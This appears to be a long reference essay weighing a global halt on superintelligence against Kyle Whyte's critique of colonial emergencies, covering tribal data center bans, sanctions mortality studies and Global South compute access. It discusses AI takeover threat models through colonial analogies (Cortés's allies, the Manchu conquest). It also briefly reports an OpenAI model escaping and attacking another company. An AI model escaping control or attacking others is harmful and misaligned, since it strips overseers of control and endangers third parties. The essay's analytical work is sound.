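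A data center project in Brazil has caused a kind of harm that water statistics don't measure. In 2025 the Anacé people asked federal authorities to cancel a $10 billion TikTok data center on their land, saying the developers had violated their right to consultation. Their leader, Roberto Anacé, told Mongabay that the project had hurt the community by "disrespectfully separating relatives, causing fights" and bringing out ambition and hatred. This is very close to what Whyte means by damage to kinship, and it happened while the project was still in dispute. The Anacé case has made no progress so far, but in Chile an environmental tribunal suspended a Google data center in 2024 after protests by Indigenous peoples, local communities and labor unions.

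### What a ban on one territory can't stop

The tribal bans should not be counted as support for a halt to superintelligence. The Cherokee task force was worried about water, air, noise and cultural sites, and a data center used only to stream films could raise most of the same objections. A halt would not necessarily remove those problems, because MIRI's draft would let companies keep running existing models, which takes a great deal of electricity. But a halt would probably weaken the case for building a data center as large as Wonder Valley.

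A local ban works well against a local harm. If the Cherokee Nation keeps a data center off its land, the people living there don't have to put up with the noise, even if the company builds the same data center in Texas. The company has many other places to try, however. Suppose it can approach 50 communities, and each independently has a 95 percent chance of refusing. The chance that at least one accepts is

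1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92

So the data center will probably go ahead even though nearly everyone who was asked said no. This needn't be a bad result if the harm stays local, since the one community that agreed might be like the Woodland Cree, who wanted a data center and negotiated a majority share.

With a superintelligence, the same 92 percent would be alarming, because a system that escaped human control would be as dangerous to the 49 communities that refused as to the one that accepted. The company would have asked even that one community only about the noise and the water.

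## Who would bear the costs under each proposal

Measures to stop a superintelligence have costs too, and many would fall on people who neither build AI nor decide what to do about it. The table compares the proposals, with separate rows at the end for the tribal bans and the construction they are meant to stop.

| Proposal | Who decides | Who pays first | Who pays if enforcement fails | Who could refuse | Compensation |
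|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airstrike on a rogue data center | A coalition of nuclear powers | AI companies in member countries | Workers at the target and people in the path of retaliation | Governments, though a holdout that keeps building risks attack | None offered |
| Pivotal act | One group with a powerful AI | Everyone who loses the use of their chips | Everyone, if the group loses control of its AI | Nobody outside the group | None offered |
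| MIRI's draft treaty | The United States and China | AI companies, researchers and chip owners | Civilians under sanctions or attack; everyone, if those fail too | The two leading powers; others would lose access to chips | Possible for chip owners and researchers |
| MAIM | Each rival state for itself | The project under sabotage | People near data centers, and many more if war follows | Nobody outside the attacking government | None offered |
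| US ban or slowdown | Congress and a federal agency | AI companies and people waiting for new medicines | Everyone, if somebody builds a superintelligence anyway | American voters, at elections | None specified |
| Tribal data center ban | The tribe's own government | Citizens who lose a job or income | People living near the data center | The tribe's citizens | None specified |
| Data centers where no ban applies | Companies and the governments that license them | People living nearby | The same people, if officials ignore limits on water or noise | Communities that control the land | Sometimes jobs, taxes or part ownership |

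### Where each kind of cost falls

The people who build AI would bear most of the lost profits and careers, and they are also the easiest to compensate. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could take over private chips under the Constitution's Takings Clause, which would oblige it to pay the owners. MIRI proposes that the coalition fund safer research jobs for former AI developers, partly so that rogue states would have to pay more to hire them. Some losses would still reach bystanders, because pension funds own shares in AI companies.

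The loss of AI's benefits would fall mostly on people who neither build AI nor decide whether to delay it. Roughly 60 million people die each year. If better AI could prevent 1 percent of those deaths, a two-month delay would mean about 100,000 more deaths and a ten-year halt about 6 million. The 1 percent is only an illustration, and MIRI's draft would allow exceptions for medical AI. Nobody could tell which patients would have lived, so those patients couldn't object as a group and nobody could compensate their families.

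Surveillance would begin with AI researchers and the owners of large clusters. Under MIRI's draft, the governments conducting the surveillance would also have to accept inspectors. Owners of ordinary computers would come under surveillance only if better algorithms made small machines dangerous.

Sanctions and war are much worse for bystanders. Under sanctions, a government that defies a ban can usually protect its own supply of food and medicine, while people with no influence over the decision go without. War would first harm the workers at a data center and could escalate to a nuclear famine that kills billions.

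If nobody acts, everyone bears the remaining danger, but not in proportion to what they gain. According to Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide*, only 32 countries host specialized AI data centers, and Africa and Latin America together have 3 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. These two regions are also home to more than a quarter of the world's people, and would suffer the same share of the deaths in an extinction. The staff of an AI company face the same danger, but they chose the work and it pays them well.

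### What sanctions do to civilians

Under both MIRI's draft treaty and the proposed coalition of middle powers, sanctions would come before force, so they are probably the first serious harm bystanders would face. *Effects of international sanctions on age-specific mortality* (Rodríguez, Rendón and Weisbrot, 2025), a peer-reviewed study in The Lancet Global Health, compared death rates in 152 countries between 1971 and 2021. It covered sanctions by the United States, the European Union and the UN, and gave more weight to unsanctioned countries that resembled the sanctioned ones.

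One study estimates that sanctions the United States or the European Union imposed unilaterally, without the UN, caused about 564,000 deaths a year from 2012 to 2021 (95 percent confidence interval 368,000 to 761,000). By comparison, about 106,000 people a year died in battle over the same period.

Sanctions reduce a government's revenue and a country's export earnings, which leaves less money for hospitals and less foreign currency for imported food and medicine. Aid organizations may also find it harder to work there. Rodríguez and colleagues found the largest effect among children under five, whose death rate rose by about 9 percent, and the smallest among people aged 60 to 80, at about 2 percent. Economic sanctions also raised infant mortality by about 6 percent in the first three years and by more than 10 percent from the seventh year on, which is worrying for a halt that might last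 decades.

Governments often impose sanctions on countries that are already at war or badly run, where more people would die anyway. To separate the effect of sanctions from these other causes, Rodríguez and colleagues checked whether death rates were already rising before sanctions began, and found no significant increase. They also used votes in the UN General Assembly, because a country that votes very differently from the United States is more likely to face US sanctions, for reasons that probably have little to do with its health care. In that test, unilateral sanctions significantly raised deaths among newborns and infants, but not in the older groups. The evidence that sanctions kill infants is therefore stronger than the evidence for the total of 564,000, which includes adults.

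Iran is an awkward case for the study. *Life expectancy is a late signal of sanctions-related harm* (Majdzadeh, 2026), a letter to the same journal, notes that Iran has faced some of the longest and most extensive sanctions in the world, yet its life expectancy shows no clear break when the sanctions changed. Majdzadeh doesn't conclude that the sanctions were harmless. A 20-year study of Iran found repeated problems with the price and supply of medicine and with continuing treatment, and households may have absorbed some of the damage before it could appear in national death rates.

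Figures from a country under sanctions can also be false. Iraq imported roughly 70 percent of its food when the UN imposed sanctions in 1990, and critics later said the sanctions had killed about half a million children. *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq* (Dyson and Cetorelli, 2017) argues that Saddam Hussein's government manipulated a survey that supported this claim, and that surveys after 2003 found no such rise in child deaths.

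Three economists recently argued that US sanctions left Venezuelans better off by constraining an authoritarian government. Rodríguez (2026), in *On the implausibility of the benign sanctions hypothesis*, replied that their projection of the economy without sanctions implied a 98 percent fall in GDP in ten years, far worse than any collapse on record. That objection to the projection is convincing. But the economy was already shrinking by 6.7 percent a year before the 2017 financial sanctions, so the sanctions are unlikely to be the whole reason it then shrank by 23.5 percent a year.

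Rodríguez also counts 53 earlier peer-reviewed studies of sanctions and living conditions, of which 52 found harm and one had ambiguous results. Rodríguez isn't a neutral judge, because he directs a nonprofit called Oil for Venezuela and is an expert witness in lawsuits involving the country. Still, it would be surprising if so many studies were wrong about the direction of the effect, though its size is much less certain.

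A treaty's sanctions might be less deadly than sanctions are on average. Rodríguez and colleagues found no statistically significant effect for UN sanctions at any age, perhaps because the UN usually says it designs them to spare civilians. But they warn that the data can't rule out a serious effect. Majdzadeh cites an earlier study that linked UN sanctions to a loss of 1.2 to 1.4 years of life expectancy. A coalition led by the United States and China could also act without the UN.

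The harm to civilians also depends on what the sanctions cover. Arms sanctions had a significant effect on deaths in only two of the seven age groups, so a ban on selling AI chips might do civilians little harm. Freezing a country's assets and cutting off its ordinary chips would be more like the economic sanctions that raised deaths at almost every age.

### What poorer countries want from computing

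Much of the debate about AI in poorer countries is about how to get more computing power, and far less is about halting superintelligence. *Who Writes AI's Rules When Someone Else Owns the Machines?*, an article from the South African Institute of International Affairs, puts Africa's share of the world's data center capacity at about 1 percent. The United States and China together have roughly 86 percent. The article warns that whoever owns the computers can set prices, decide what may run on them and cut off access, as recent export controls on chips have shown.

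At India's AI summit in 2026, more than 80 countries endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which makes wider access to computing an objective. Civil society groups from the Global South want the UN to go further. In a statement published by CIPESA, an African digital policy organization, they call for a "CERN for AI," a public network of research centers that would give developing countries access to computing. According to Third World Network, they also complain that even open-source models often depend on infrastructure that a few corporations control.

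The shared clusters that MIRI would open to members could meet part of this demand. A treaty that guaranteed poorer countries a fixed share of the clusters' chips would give many of them more computing power than they have now. But the United States and China would still set the terms, and SAIIA objects to depending on machines that somebody else controls. MIRI also concedes that monitoring would cost a lot relative to a small country's economy.

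The limit on training would affect some projects in poorer countries and leave others alone. An African team built InkubaLM, a small model for languages including isiZulu and isiXhosa. It has about 0.4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and its training text came to about 2.4 billion tokens, or pieces of words. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training it took about

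6 × (4 × 10^8) × (2.4 × 10^9) ≈ 6 × 10^18 FLOP

This is less than a thousandth of the level at which a developer would need permission, but a national language model that cost $2 million to train would probably be illegal.

The richest labs would face the same limit, so countries that are behind could catch up. They could also keep using open models they had already downloaded, such as the DeepSeek model that Malaysia used for its national AI program. In some places electricity is a tighter limit than any treaty would be. Kenya suspended a billion-dollar data center in May 2026 because it would have used a third of the country's generating capacity.

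How much these countries would lose from a halt depends on how much they could expect to gain from more powerful AI. *AI and the Global South* (2026), a paper from the South Centre, an intergovernmental organization of developing countries, predicts both transformative benefits and risks. It recommends flexible rules that suit each country's needs. Such rules would be hard to reconcile with a two-member council that can change the limits for everyone.

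*The Invisibility Hypothesis* (2026) is less hopeful about the benefits, warning that increasingly capable AI may widen the gap between countries. It asks what automated science and government would mean for people who barely appear in the data and work largely outside the formal economy. If they would receive little of the gains, they would lose less from a halt than a patient in Boston would, but they would have just as much reason to fear extinction.

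### How far the burden on the powerful goes

Defenders of a halt can point out that colonial emergencies took from the weak to benefit the strong, while a halt would stop the most ambitious projects of some of the world's richest companies. They are right about the prohibition itself, since very few organizations can afford a frontier training run and a ban on such runs would take nobody's home or fishing ground.

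The argument gets weaker as enforcement escalates. Restrictions on ordinary chips would affect phone buyers and hospitals in countries that stay out, and broader sanctions could kill children there. Rodríguez and colleagues estimate that 77 percent of deaths from sanctions since 1970 were among people aged 0 to 15 or 60 to 80. Most people in those age groups don't have jobs, and very few build AI.

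*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda that includes plans for a halt, says it may be easiest for the United States to start with a halt at home, but that forcing other countries to halt first might be more politically viable. Under the second plan, the leading country would use its power to make weaker countries bear the burden before it gave up anything itself.

Adding up expected deaths would do little to prevent this. In the Lancet study, deaths from unilateral sanctions average about 0.02 percent of the population a year. In a country of 50 million people, that is 10,000 deaths a year, or 100,000 over ten years. With 8.3 billion people alive, those sanctions would save as many expected lives as they took if they lowered the risk of extinction by only 1 in 83,000. Anyone who takes the danger seriously will think that almost any sanctions pass this test, especially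 sanctions on small countries.

A threat can work without anyone carrying it out. Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition led by the United States and China could attract nearly all other states, even if some were reluctant. If every country joined and complied, sanctions would kill nobody. But a reluctant government that signs to avoid sanctions has agreed under pressure, which falls short of free, prior and informed consent.

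### Sharing a benefit and agreeing to its price

If the danger is real, everyone would benefit from a successful halt, including a child in a country under sanctions, who would also die if a superintelligence killed everybody. Supporters might point to this as a reason for a halt, and it is an excellent one, but it doesn't show that anyone has agreed to how the costs are shared. The people who fished at Celilo Falls also lived in the country that the dam's supporters said they were helping to defend, but benefiting from that defense didn't mean they had agreed to lose the falls.

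A halt would protect humanity just as well if the richest countries paid for all the monitoring, exempted food and medicine from every sanction, and compensated the bystanders they harmed. The value of survival is a reason to accept whatever burdens a halt requires, but it can't justify burdens that a fairer treaty would avoid.

Philosophers have argued about a much milder version of this problem. Robert Nozick imagined neighbors who take turns entertaining everyone over a public address system. You have enjoyed listening, and now they say it is your turn to give up a day. Nozick thought you didn't owe them the day, because you had never agreed to the scheme. George Klosko answered that some goods, such as national defense, are so necessary that people can owe a share of the cost without having accepted them, provided the burdens are fair. Survival is surely necessary enough, but a halt that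 relied on sanctions against poor countries would have much more trouble meeting his fairness condition.

Governments shouldn't be able to use consent as an excuse for leaving the burden to others, either. A government that welcomed a halt but refused to bear any of the burden would be taking advantage of the rest. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to examine the common assumption that pausing superintelligence is against a state's interest. If a moratorium would in fact serve most states, advocates have a good chance of persuading their governments with evidence and fair terms, and less excuse for starting with threats.

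A government that keeps trying to build a superintelligence is endangering everyone else, so other countries may be justified in stopping the project, even by force. That justification doesn't extend to a sick child in the same country, who isn't endangering anybody.

AI companies also appeal to shared benefits when they promise that their work will help all of humanity. Perhaps it will, but they have asked hardly anyone outside the industry to accept the risk. A treaty could do better by stating all the harms it would cause before anyone signs. MIRI's draft specifies how many chips make a cluster forbidden, and it could be just as exact about which goods sanctions may not block and who compensates families if sanctions block them anyway.

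## Whether a critique of colonial emergencies applies to AI

Whyte wrote about dams, missions, forests and wind farms, and a reader might doubt that lessons from those cases apply to a machine that could kill everyone. Whyte says only that the essay's ideas are "possibly relevant to other crises," and mentions work on states of exception, in which governments suspend ordinary law during an emergency.

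Two searches of the general web and two of a large archive of research papers found no published work that applies Whyte's essay to a halt on AI, though so few searches could easily have missed one. Several critics have made related charges against talk of AI doom, but the case for extending Whyte's argument is this reference's reconstruction, as are the replies not attributed to a named writer.

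The case for applying Whyte's critique to AI begins with the differences among his emergencies, which were exhausted soil, endangered souls, the Soviet Union and a warming climate. Some of these threats were more real than others, but each time people with power decided that something terrible was close and treated harm to others as acceptable. If the same reasoning led to wrongs in response to such different dangers, the kind of danger probably matters less than the reasoning, and fears about AI deserve the same scrutiny.

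Whyte also retells a warning from the Anishinaabe, a group of related peoples around the Great Lakes that includes the Potawatomi. In a story of seven or eight fires, each standing for an era, people have to judge whether newcomers are showing the face of kinship or the face of death, knowing that a friendly face can be a mask. Whyte applies this to climate projects, where the friendly face is the promise to stop climate change. The warning applies just as well to a coalition that offers to save humanity from superintelligence, or to a company that offers to cure diseases with it. People can heed the warning and still accept some offers, but they need to ask what the people making them have done before.

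### Conquest as a metaphor

Writers on AI risk already use colonial history, mostly to explain what a superintelligence could do to the rest of us. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that if only one state had such a system, its rivals could find it "as overwhelming as the Conquistadors were to the Aztecs." They turn next to preventive attacks, citing Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, who proposed nuclear strikes to stop the Soviet Union's rise, and the United States, which seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. They use the Aztecs' fate to explain why one great power might attack another, and don't discuss how the Aztecs' descendants view it.

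Schmidt also wrote a book with Henry Kissinger and Craig Mundie that likens the arrival of AI to that of the conquistadors. Lobo quotes the passage in *The Silicon Conquistadors*.

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) goes through the history in more detail. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. For the final assault on the Aztec capital two years later, he had about 1,000 Spanish soldiers and between 80,000 and 200,000 Indigenous allies. Kokotajlo infers that an AI wouldn't need godlike technology to take over the world. It might need only somewhat better tools and strategy, and it could side with some humans against others. Kokotajlo admits to not being a historian, and adds that calling the conquerors successful doesn't mean that what they achieved was good.

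Kokotajlo mentions another lesson without developing it. Cortés found allies among peoples who resented Aztec rule, and the Spanish later broke their treaties with those allies and took control of the whole region. A small country deciding whether to back one side in an AI race or join a coalition led by two great powers could learn more from the experience of those allies than from that of Cortés.

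*Precedents for the Unprecedented* collects historical parallels for thirteen ways a superintelligence could go wrong. One compares humanity to Aboriginal people under British colonization and warns that our interests could become "as politically irrelevant as those of indigenous communities within colonial empires." This conveys the danger well, but it shows conquered peoples only in defeat. More than 1.5 million people in Mexico still speak Nahuatl, the Aztecs' language, and the Cherokee Nation has a government that can ban data centers. These peoples know a great deal about keeping a language or a government alive after a catastrophe, and a writer who uses them only as examples of defeat won't think to ask them about it.

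The same essay comes closer to Whyte's concern when it discusses the Manchu conquest of China. In 1644 a Ming general let a Manchu army through the Great Wall to help defeat a rebellion, and the Manchus stayed to rule the country. The essay warns that people might similarly bring in a powerful AI to deal with a crisis and then be unable to remove it. That is a good argument against giving emergency powers to an AI, and much of it also applies to giving them to a government.

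People from colonized regions have drawn their own conclusions from the metaphor. Lobo, who writes as a Latin American, agrees that an AI could subjugate all of humanity. Geoffrey Hinton has suggested giving AI a kind of maternal instinct so that it would protect the weaker beings in its care. Lobo replies that such an AI might still practice a "benign colonialism," like the boarding schools in Canada and Australia that harmed Native children while trying to replace their culture. Science and Nonduality's podcast episode *The Great AI Unraveling, Part 2* summarizes the Lakota broadcaster Tiokasin Ghosthorse as describing AI as "the latest ship on the shore." The Stanford Humanities Center recounts a discussion in which the Māori professor Rangi Matamua asked whether AI is "the new colonizer for Indigenous peoples." Ghosthorse and Matamua seem to mean the AI that companies are building now,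 whereas Hendrycks and colleagues fear what a rival state might do with a future system.

The metaphor also owes something to ideas that colonizers used. *The Problem with Intelligence* (Cave, 2020) examines the role of intelligence in patriarchy, colonialism and scientific racism, and argues that equating intelligence with dominance "fosters fears of superintelligence." People who believe that the most intelligent should rule have reason to fear a machine more intelligent than they are. *Making Kin with the Machines* (Lewis, Arista and colleagues, 2018) starts instead from the belief, common to many Indigenous traditions, that "Man is neither height nor centre of creation." These traditions recognize animals, plants and even rocks as kin, and the paper explores how people might form such relationships with machines.

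Cave may well be right about where some of the fear comes from. But you can fear conquest without believing that anyone has a right to rule. Kokotajlo attributes the Spanish victory to better weapons and more experience of conquering people, neither of which gave them any right to Mexico.

### Critics who see a bid for power

Other critics look at who gains from warnings of AI doom. They have very different politics, and some would oppose each other's remedies.

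Syed Mustafa Ali of the Open University makes the most sweeping charge. In *“White Crisis” and/as “Existential Risk”*, Ali connects talk of existential risk from AI with "White Crisis," a racial phenomenon with older religious roots. Ali interprets both as parts of a strategy, "albeit perhaps merely rhetorical," for keeping white people dominant while others contest their power. This claim is hard to test against any particular proposal because it describes a pattern that spans centuries.

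In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) make the related claim that calls to prevent human extinction treat wealthy white people as if they were all of humanity and leave Black people unprotected. As evidence, they used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found that the share devoted to AI safety rose from 0.5 to 6.4 percent. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race, none made it central, and none named Black communities.

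Part of this result comes from how Silva and Oduro sorted the papers. They gave each paper one main topic and defined research on discrimination as ethics, so a paper mainly about racial harm would rarely have counted as safety research. Their finding that no safety paper even named Black communities is harder to explain away, although they searched only titles and abstracts.

In their book *Calamity Theory*, Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods mainly criticize the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who hopes people can escape mortality by becoming posthuman. They think reducing existential risk makes sense only if we start from concrete suffering, such as colonialism, racism and economic oppression. They want "collective decision-making, consent, and hospitality at a planetary level," and accept that this may require a kind of planetary government. A worldwide halt could fit their politics well if people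 everywhere helped decide on it.

James O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, is more concerned with the companies. His *The Politics Of Superintelligence* calls the prophecy of superintelligence "a strategy for power." He argues that executives who warn of a catastrophe while racing to build the technology make themselves look indispensable and draw attention away from the workers their software already monitors. O'Sullivan writes, "If extinction is at stake, then public deliberation becomes a luxury we cannot afford." MIRI used nearly the same words, approvingly, about historical grievances between great powers. But O'Sullivan mainly criticizes the belief that nobody can stop superintelligence, and his remedies include international limits on the most dangerous research, so someone who supported a halt could agree with much of what he says.

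In *Frontier Panic* (2026), the geographer Stephanie Wakefield argues that AI has replaced climate change as the catastrophe experts use to claim a right to govern. In both cases, specialists announce a dangerous threshold and then put themselves in charge of how close everyone else may come to it. Wakefield grants that some of the risks are real, but wants Americans to be free to experiment with powerful models and admires the old western frontier as a place where people could experiment. O'Sullivan thinks talk of extinction helps companies escape regulation, while Wakefield thinks it will bring too much regulation, so their critiques of AI safety don't support the same conclusion.

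Wakefield and Whyte both distrust the language of climate crisis, but Whyte's critique also counts against Wakefield. The frontier Wakefield admires was the advance of settlers onto Indigenous land, yet Wakefield mentions "recurrent conflict with American Indian nations" only in passing. Wakefield also describes an emergency, writing that the real apocalypse threatening America is "the loss of the frontier" and that there is only a brief opening to experiment before rules prevent it. A reader of Whyte would ask whose present this story favors, and what happened to the people who already lived on the frontier.

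Nina Sangma, who is Garo and works for the Asia Indigenous Peoples Pact, takes the danger more seriously than any of these critics. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In *Artificial Intelligence and Indigenous Peoples’ Realities*, Sangma describes the signatories' fears as "well founded" and warns that AI could soon outsmart people "out of existence." Sangma also calls Big Tech "colonization in fancy code," and sees no conflict between the two views. Because governments and companies have a bad record on Indigenous lands, Sangma doesn't expect them to regulate AI ethically on their own, and wants civil society to press for strong rules and a global framework. Of the positions discussed here, Sangma's comes closest to a case for a halt that takes colonialism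 seriously.

### Whether a self-serving warning can still be true

An advocate of a halt can reply that showing who gains from a claim doesn't show that the claim is false. A small calculation makes the point. Suppose you think there is a 10 percent chance that superintelligence would kill everyone, and then the head of an AI company warns that it would. If company heads give such warnings 90 percent of the time when the danger is real and 30 percent of the time when it isn't, your estimate should rise to

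(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.25

Now suppose you learn that warnings attract investors, and that company heads would give them 90 percent of the time whether or not the danger was real. The warning is then no evidence either way, so your estimate should go back to 10 percent. It shouldn't drop to zero, because a motive for giving a warning doesn't show that the danger is absent.

Critics can fairly answer that most people have little except testimony to go on, so asking who profits is one of the most useful things they can do. But the public now has other evidence. Even Wakefield, who calls the reaction a panic, accepts that an OpenAI model escaped and attacked another company in July 2026. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) found hardly any scholarly work that made a rigorous, systematic case against the warnings, so critics who wanted to show that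 the danger was unreal, and not just useful to somebody, still had most of that work to do.

Some advocates make a different mistake. Silva and Oduro quote Max Tegmark, a founder of the Future of Life Institute, who answered a question about dangers such as biometric surveillance by saying that after extinction "all these other issues cease to even matter." Extinction would end those issues, but that doesn't justify neglecting them while people are alive. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price criticizes a *Nature* editorial for the reverse error, telling people to stop talking about an AI doomsday because AI already does harm. Price asks why we shouldn't care about both, since good regulation has to deal with both.

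The argument about truth also does not refute Whyte's critique, because Whyte accepts that a crisis can be genuine. The argument is much stronger against Ali and O'Sullivan.

### Whether forbidding a project can dispossess people

Another reply is that a halt to AI development takes nobody's land. Supporters of the dam at Celilo used an emergency to get a project built, whereas a halt would forbid one. The people it stopped would therefore be in the position of the dam's builders, not of the people who fished there.

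The Benet lost their home because of the park's rules at Mount Elgon, so a prohibition can dispossess people too. But a limit on large chip clusters is different because almost nobody owns a frontier data center, whereas the Benet lived from the forest. A halt consisting only of that limit would be hard to call colonial.

The comparison is more useful for considering who enforces the rule. Sangma describes an Indian law that gives the army sweeping powers in "disturbed areas," which in the northeast coincide with Indigenous lands. Governments there justify surveillance as protection against terrorists and "antinationals," labels they can apply to almost any critic. A treaty that required every government to search for hidden chips would give some of them another justification for surveillance they already wanted to carry out.

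Advocates could reduce this danger by keeping the inspectors' powers narrow. For example, inspectors could check chips and electricity use without gaining access to people's messages, and the treaty could bar them from passing what they find to the police unless it concerns a forbidden training run. These limits would probably reduce safety only slightly, since a very large training run needs a lot of hardware and electricity, which inspectors could still check.

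### Whether opposing the companies settles the matter

O'Sullivan's charge fits an executive who warns of superintelligence while racing to build it, but not the many people who want the race to stop, because people who ask governments to restrain an industry are probably not trying to protect its power. For example, in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, Mattila interviews David Krueger, a computer scientist who spent six months helping to set up Britain's AI Safety Institute and then left. Krueger thinks human extinction is "more likely than not" unless governments change course.

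However, people can oppose one powerful group and strengthen another. John Collier advocated for Indigenous cultures and tribal sovereignty, yet Whyte thinks it can be argued that Collier's reforms of tribal government expanded settler control. Similarly, somebody who sincerely wants to restrain OpenAI could end up giving the United States and China more control over everyone else's computers. Sincerity is a good reason to trust the motives of people who propose a halt, but other countries still need to check what powers the halt would leave behind and who would hold them.

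### Whether there is time to ask

Whyte's view is hardest to reconcile with the fear of extinction on the question of time. Whyte writes that kinship relationships "cannot be established overnight," and offers no guarantee that ecological problems will wait while people build them. In *Indigenous science (fiction) for the Anthropocene*, Whyte explains that some Indigenous people see the present as already dystopian because colonial violence has transformed their societies. From that point of view, an emergency measure that preserves the present may not be worth much.

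An advocate of a halt can answer that those earlier catastrophes left survivors. The Potawatomi whom the government forced onto the Great Plains have descendants who can still demand justice. Extinction would end every relationship, so anyone who values kinship has a strong reason to value survival.

The thinkers Whyte draws on don't take survival for granted, though. Whyte quotes the Syilx writer Jeannette Armstrong, who says that if people can't live up to their responsibilities, "we're not needed here, and we won't be here." Whyte treats this as realism, and as a reason to make a better world rather than give up. It is a serious view, but people who hold it can't accept extinction on behalf of those who would rather survive and repair the damage later.

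How long a halt should wait for wider consent depends partly on whether consent would help it last. Let *h* be the yearly chance of extinction without a halt, *d* the delay in years, *R* the risk that a lasting halt would remove, and *g* the amount by which wider consent raises the chance that the halt lasts. Waiting lowers the overall risk when

*g* × *R* > *h* × *d*

With a yearly risk of 2 percent, waiting six months for consent adds one percentage point of risk. If a lasting halt would remove 20 points of risk, consent has to raise the chance that the halt lasts by more than 5 points to justify the delay. That seems achievable when a country makes chips or could host a secret data center, because it could wreck the agreement. But an agreement can last without the consent of people who have no power to wreck it, just as the Dalles Dam has lasted almost 70 years without the consent of the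 tribes it harmed. This calculation therefore gives no reason to wait for a nation of 4,000 people with no chips.

An advocate who consults people only because it helps the halt succeed will tend to leave out the peoples Whyte writes about. They have to be included as a matter of justice, even when that makes nobody safer. Consulting them needn't take much extra time, because the United States and China would probably negotiate for months or years and could consult other peoples during that time. Trust may take generations to build, but negotiators could include a right of appeal, or a list of goods that sanctions may not block, in the first draft of an agreement.

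Whyte's view doesn't rule out drastic action. Whyte retells an Anishinaabe story, published by Basil Johnston, in which humans depend on the animals for food, shelter and labor but abuse them, so the animals call a meeting to win their freedom. Losing the animals' help would be a disaster for the humans, but in the story the crisis comes from the humans' abuse, not from the animals' meeting.

A halt that shut down data centers could meet Whyte's standard, even if it was drastic for AI companies, as long as the people who had to live with it had helped decide on it. The same shutdown would fail that standard if a single group imposed it on its own authority, even if it saved just as many lives. Whyte and the advocates of a halt could therefore agree that superintelligence is dangerous and should be stopped, but disagree about who has the authority to stop it.
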